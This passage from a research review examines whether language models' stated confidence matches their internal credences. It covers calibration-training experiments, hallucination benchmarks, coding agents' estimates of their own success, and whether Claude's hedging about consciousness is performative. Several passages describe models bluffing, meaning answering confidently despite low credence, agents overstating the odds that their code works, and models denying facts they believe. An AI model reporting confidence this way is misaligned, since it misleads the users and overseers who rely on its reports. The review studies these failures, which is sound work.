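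The registered version failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The training questions were limited to those on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. Nearly all of these had a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the same answers but randomly shuffled percentages, it stayed at 0.501, so learning the format of a confidence report was not enough. Cacioli ran this experiment after seeing the earlier failure and used only one small model, so the result needs to be replicated. The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. It used these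 two extremes because the model had got 85% of the training questions either right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten.

Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. False answers in the training data can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell as much in the registered version, which had excluded them.

Cacioli calls the method a distillation of self-consistency, but its targets count right answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would learn to report 5% under this method, but would learn to say "certain" under Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

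### What each target secures

The methods differ most on such stable errors. The table shows what each one trains the model to do when every sampled answer to a training question is the same and wrong.

| Method | What the report should match | Needs an answer key | Target for a stable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Agreement among sampled answers | No | "Certain" |
| RLCR | Whether this answer is right | Yes | 0% |
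| DCPO | Half this answer, half the success rate of the group | Yes | 0% |
| Cacioli's distillation | Success rate over ten samples | Yes | 5% |

A model can learn to report 0% confidence in an error it makes consistently only if something distinguishes that error from the answers it consistently gets right. Otherwise, training that uses a proper scoring rule to reward reports according to whether the answers are right pushes the reports for both kinds of answer towards the overall share that are right. This training aims at calibration. It also makes the reports match the model's credences if the credences change along with the reports, or if the credences were already accurate and the model learns to base its reports on them. But a model might learn that 60% of its answers about medicine are right and report 60% for every answer about medicine. Those reports would be calibrated, but they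 wouldn't match the model's credences if its credences in the individual answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

Rewarding agreement with sampling avoids this problem, but it trains the model to match its consistency across samples, which can be a poor measure of its credence. If a model repeats an answer out of habit, or if it has a credence of 0.6 and always gives its best guess, its consistency is close to 1 and it will learn to say "certain". In the second case, the training would teach it to exaggerate.

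### Transfer to new tasks

An honest agent should report its confidence truthfully on any subject, so a method that works only on its training questions has probably taught something narrower than honesty. The table compares each method's results on its own task and on others. The RLCR rows use the model trained only for correctness as the starting point.

| Method and measure | Training task | Other tasks | Change in accuracy, training task | Change in accuracy, other tasks |
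|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, OLMo 2 13B (averaged faithfulness) | 0.52 → 0.78 | 0.53 → 0.76 and 0.77 | −1.7 points | −3.3 and −0.4 points |
| RLCR on HotpotQA (ECE) | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | −0.9 points | +2.3 points |
| RLCR on mathematics (ECE) | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | −0.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Cacioli's distillation, second attempt (AUROC) | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.62 | −7.5 points | +23.2 points |

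Faithful Uncertainty Tuning worked almost as well when transferred to other tasks, but those were also short factual questions. RLCR was tested on a larger shift, from reading several paragraphs to mathematics and science. The model still ranked answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, but its calibration got much worse. This would be expected if the model had learned to detect which answers are weak but not how hard each new subject is.

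Cacioli's model made its large gain in accuracy on MMLU, where the training also changed the format of its answers. The shuffled control can't show what caused the gain, because a program could read only 66 of the control's 498 answers.

### Changes to the wording, the signal or the link

A faithfulness score can rise for three reasons. The model may shift all its wording, for example by softening every answer. Its internal confidence signal may move towards the wording. Or the wording may follow the signal more closely, so that the model hedges more where it is less confident, and only this change makes an individual hedge more informative.

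When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B ordinary training for correctness, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied much less between answers. A model that never hedges would look more faithful after such training, even with the same wording, because its confidence would be closer to the certainty it expresses, though it would still get many questions wrong.

The experiments guard against these alternatives to different degrees. Eikema and colleagues' comparison of answers before and after training makes a large change in the signal unlikely. Cacioli's shuffled percentages rule out the possibility that only the format changed, but the loss of accuracy shows that training altered the answers as well as the reports. DCPO applies its two rewards to different tokens, but both update the same network, so training the report could alter the computations behind the answer.

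*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after calibration training. After training, the activations at the confidence report were more neatly ordered from low to high, mainly in the late layers, and the model reported low confidence on most of its errors. The paper takes this to mean that the signal already existed and that training improved its translation into words. The result fits that account, but almost any successful training of the report would make those activations more orderly. Miao and Ungar's steering sets the stated number to match a probe's estimate without retraining the model, which likewise shows that the reports can change while the estimate stays the same.

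Probing a model before and after training is a more direct test. However, when Sarfati and colleagues reproduced the DCPO recipe, the questions used to train the probes overlapped with those used to train the model. They warn that similar results from probes on different models therefore don't show that training left the representations unchanged. A fair comparison would use questions that neither the probes nor the model had seen. It could also test whether a model that has learned to say "60%" instead of "90%" now turns down bets it used to accept. If it still accepts them, the training has changed its reports but not the confidence it acts on.

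## Deployed systems and the people who read their hedges

Most people use language models as finished products. They can't probe a model's activations, they don't know what rewards shaped it, and they usually ask a question only once, so they can't see how consistent its answers are. Outsiders can still measure how a product behaves when it lacks an answer and how readers react to its responses.

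### Guesses on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual recall that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models had to answer without search tools. The prompt told the model to give just the answer, or to be clear that it didn't know, because this was better than a wrong answer. A second model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. From these grades the firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

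hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't enter the formula. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to calculate how each model's replies were divided. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, Opus 5.5's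 share of correct answers, and all the figures for wrong, partial and missing answers are approximate because they are calculated from rounded numbers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 4% | 38% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 |
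| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The model with the best net score therefore has one of the worst hallucination rates in the table. At the other extreme, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%.

### Why the rate does not measure honesty

An honest agent can have a high hallucination rate, if the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus declined questions. Suppose an agent has perfectly calibrated credences and answers whenever its credence is above 0.5, which maximizes its expected net score. Its credence is 0.7 on 50 of 100 questions and 0.3 on the other 50. It answers the first 50, gets 15 of them wrong and declines the rest, so its rate is 15/65, or 23%. Now suppose it learns more, and its credence is 0.7 on 90 questions and 0.3 on 10. It gets 27 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 27/37, or 73%. The agent is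 as honest as before, but there are fewer questions it knows it can't answer.

The rate also counts sincere mistakes and bluffs alike. GPT-6.2 Astra might have had a credence of 0.95 in most of its wrong answers, in which case it faithfully reported false beliefs. Or it might have had a credence of 0.2 and stated the answers without hedging anyway. The rate would be 59% in either case. A bluff that happened to be right would count as a correct answer and be left out of the calculation.

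Hedges could in principle separate the two cases, but the test leaves little room for them. The original prompt calls for only the answer, and a wrong answer contradicts the correct one whether or not it begins with "I think". The grading instructions treat one hedged reply as not attempted, but only because it begins with an admission that the model doesn't know. To find out which answers were bluffs, a researcher would have to measure the model's internal confidence on the same questions, for example by asking each one twenty times. Jackson and colleagues scored a single run, because the net score hardly changed when they repeated the test.

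Still, Argon declines far more often than the others under the same instructions, and a reader is much less likely to get a false answer from it. But on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found it 5 points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model. Argon may know less, or it may decline some questions that it would have got right. If it declines such questions when its credence is high, "I don't know" understates its confidence.

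Figures from different tests can't be compared. On the earlier version, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% and GPT-6 Astra's was 51%, almost the same as its later 50%. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. Rates of 2% and 51% for one model can't be measurements of the same thing.

### OpenAI's test of its own guidance

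OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) tests how well the company's models follow its Model Spec, including the parts on honesty and uncertainty. The test uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the document. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. It scores each response five times, and a response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

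These percentages are weak evidence about stated uncertainty. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so the score for any one clause depends on a handful of replies, and Guo and Wolfe themselves call the test "low-resolution". It also doesn't yet cover agents at work. The bigger limitation is that the grader sees only the response, so it can't check whether a model that says "I think" about the date of a battle is 60% or 99% sure of it. It can check that a model admits uncertainty about the MD5 hash of "gremlin", because any model without a tool should be unsure of that.

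### Agents' estimates of their own success

When a coding agent reports that a repair "should work", it is forecasting the outcome of a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such forecasts on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. After one agent attempted a task, a second agent running on the same model read the proposed code and estimated the probability that it was right. The second agent could search the code but not run tests. The researchers also asked for estimates partway through the work.

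| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too confident about finished code, and their confidence barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Estimates made before the work began did slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), although the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

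Claude's estimates of success fell during the work by almost the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Three quarters of the way through, its average estimate was below its true success rate. A manager who took the falling estimates as sensible doubt and stopped every such run would stop runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because another function would still leave out the missing field, and the repair did fail. For Claude and Gemini, the bug hunt lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, though not by enough to rule out chance. For GPT, it lowered confidence by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the estimates fell without becoming better at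 separating the two. A formula that rescaled GPT's original estimates calibrated them much better than the bug hunt did.

This is strong evidence of miscalibration but weak evidence about faithfulness. The reviewer runs on the same network as the agent that wrote the code, but it has none of that agent's activations from the work, so it is forecasting another agent's success rather than reporting how sure that agent was. The reviewer may also believe its forecast, even if the forecast is miscalibrated. A test of faithfulness would give the working agent a choice, such as whether to pay for another round of checks before submitting the code. An agent that says "73%" and then buys every available check probably has a lower credence than it states.

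When an agent states its confidence as it works, it can be unclear what the number refers to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent attaches a number from 0 to 100 to every action. The number should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far, not the probability that the latest step was right. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 97% chance, the whole task has only a 54% chance of success. A user who reads "97% confident" beside one step may expect the whole task to be nearly certain to succeed. The experimental set-up also records a missing number as 50%, even though the agent never stated that confidence.

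Kaddour and colleagues' tasks took no more than about 15 minutes. On longer research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared stated confidence, token probabilities and consistency at successive stages, and concluded that early uncertainty can't predict failure. Agents in these tasks often abandon one line of search for another, so an agent's early doubts may be accurate about a plan it later drops.

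### Claude's uncertainty about its own nature

Nobody can check an agent's answer to some questions, including whether it is conscious. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.5 this, it said it noticed something like curiosity or satisfaction but didn't know whether any experience lay behind it. GPT-5.4 said it didn't think it was conscious, although OpenAI's 2025 guidance had its models treat the question as open. Gemini 3.1 Pro also said it didn't believe it was conscious. The online essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* compares these replies and asks whether Claude holds the view it expresses.

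The case that Claude's hedges are a performance begins with Anthropic's own statements. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude's interests matter morally. Kyle Fish of Anthropic said in an interview that the company aims for Claude to respond with uncertainty that reflects Anthropic's own, and that training overwhelmingly shapes such answers. If training rewards "I'm genuinely uncertain" and penalises a confident yes or no, a model will learn the phrase whatever its credence. Claude also hedges in the same way about unrelated subjects, which suggests a habit of speech. Models trained on much the same human writing give different answers depending on who made them, as one would expect if each answer followed a company policy.

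Anthropic has partly conceded the point. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that the model's attraction to this topic "does appear excessive, and in some cases overly performative", a passage the essay quotes. Anthropic also studied the model's hedges with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and often traced them to training material about uncertainty over a model's consciousness and experience.

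The reply is that people also acquire most of their views by being taught. Someone who learned at school that the Sun is a star believes it sincerely, even if they can name the lesson that taught them. Faithfulness doesn't depend on how the speaker acquired a credence. Influence functions therefore can't settle the dispute, because they would also trace a sincere belief to the texts that taught it. Anthropic says it wants Claude to question the constitution and report disagreement, and Fish said that if Claude has an independent perspective, its answers should reflect that too.

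The essay contrasts a Claude that training has pushed into expressing uncertainty with one that has considered Anthropic's reasons and agrees. Training might instead leave Claude with a credence of around 0.4 that it is conscious, without any reasoning behind it. "I'm uncertain" would then be a faithful report, though not of an informed judgement. Or Claude might have no credence on the question. "I don't know" would still be roughly right, but calling the question interesting "to sit with" would wrongly suggest that Claude had weighed it.

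Several kinds of evidence could separate a view that Claude holds from a phrase that it has learned:

| Test | If Claude holds the view | If it has learned only the words |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a system just like Claude under another name | It is about equally uncertain | It may give a confident answer |
| Supply a strong argument for one side | Its answer shifts, and so do its answers to related questions | The same phrases return, or only the wording changes |
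| Examine its activations as it answers | They resemble its activations when it is unsure of a fact | They resemble those for statements it takes to be false |

The last test has precedents. The essay points to Chinese models that deny politically sensitive facts without believing their own denials, and to models whose denials that they can introspect seem to be linked to deception. But a probe trained on facts about cities might not work on questions about consciousness, because such probes transfer badly between subjects. Bets about consciousness are even less useful, because nobody could ever establish who had won.

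On the evidence so far, training accounts for much of how often Claude hedges and in what style, as Anthropic accepts, so the hedges' earnest tone isn't good evidence of careful introspection. This doesn't settle what credence Claude has, if any. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.4's denial, because a confident answer is just as easy to train as an uncertain one.

### How readers respond

Even a perfectly faithful report of uncertainty fails if readers misinterpret it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates were a poorer guide to which answers were right than the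 models' internal confidence.

Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the hedges in the explanations to the models' internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore use informative hedges, but ordinary answers contain few of them, and readers also rely on cues, such as length, that don't indicate accuracy.

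The grammar of a hedge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The two phrases express much the same doubt, so a scale that assigned both the same probability would not capture this difference in how readers respond. The experiment used the language models and search products of its time, and people who now use such systems daily may have learned to skip over "I'm not sure".

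### Faithful reports that readers misread

These results complicate how researchers measure faithfulness. If a page of explanation makes a claim seem more probable to readers, then length adds to the claim's decisiveness just as a confident word does. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.6 answers "probably", and readers who start at 0.5 move to 0.7 after a short answer and to 0.8 after a long one. By the squared-error measure of expected damage, the short answer leaves them no better off, because 0.5 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.6. The long answer leaves them worse off by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. A model judge that scores answers mainly by their hedges would give both the same score.

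When most readers misread a statement in the same way, an agent can correct for this by choosing different words, for the same reason that it should use "possible" as its readers do. In this example it could say "slightly more likely than not", or cut the explanation. But cutting the explanation may remove evidence that a careful reader needs to form an independent view. Putting the uncertain claim and its hedge first, with the details after, might prevent the misreading and keep the evidence, but someone would have to test that on readers.

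An agent with a credence of 0.6 should say "60%", even if its readers inflate everything it tells them. It could say "50%" to compensate, but no single adjustment suits every reader, and a program that uses the number to decide whether to ask for human approval will take it literally. The product should instead help people interpret the number, for example by showing separately how often past answers at 60% were right.

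Some misreadings are beyond the agent's control. A person in a hurry may copy the answer without the hedge, much as about half of Wintle and colleagues' participants ignored the table that defined the terms. The reader is then misinformed even though the agent was honest. Developers have reason to care about this because users' ratings help train later models. If people rate long, confident answers more highly, training on those ratings may teach a model to write answers that readers trust too much.
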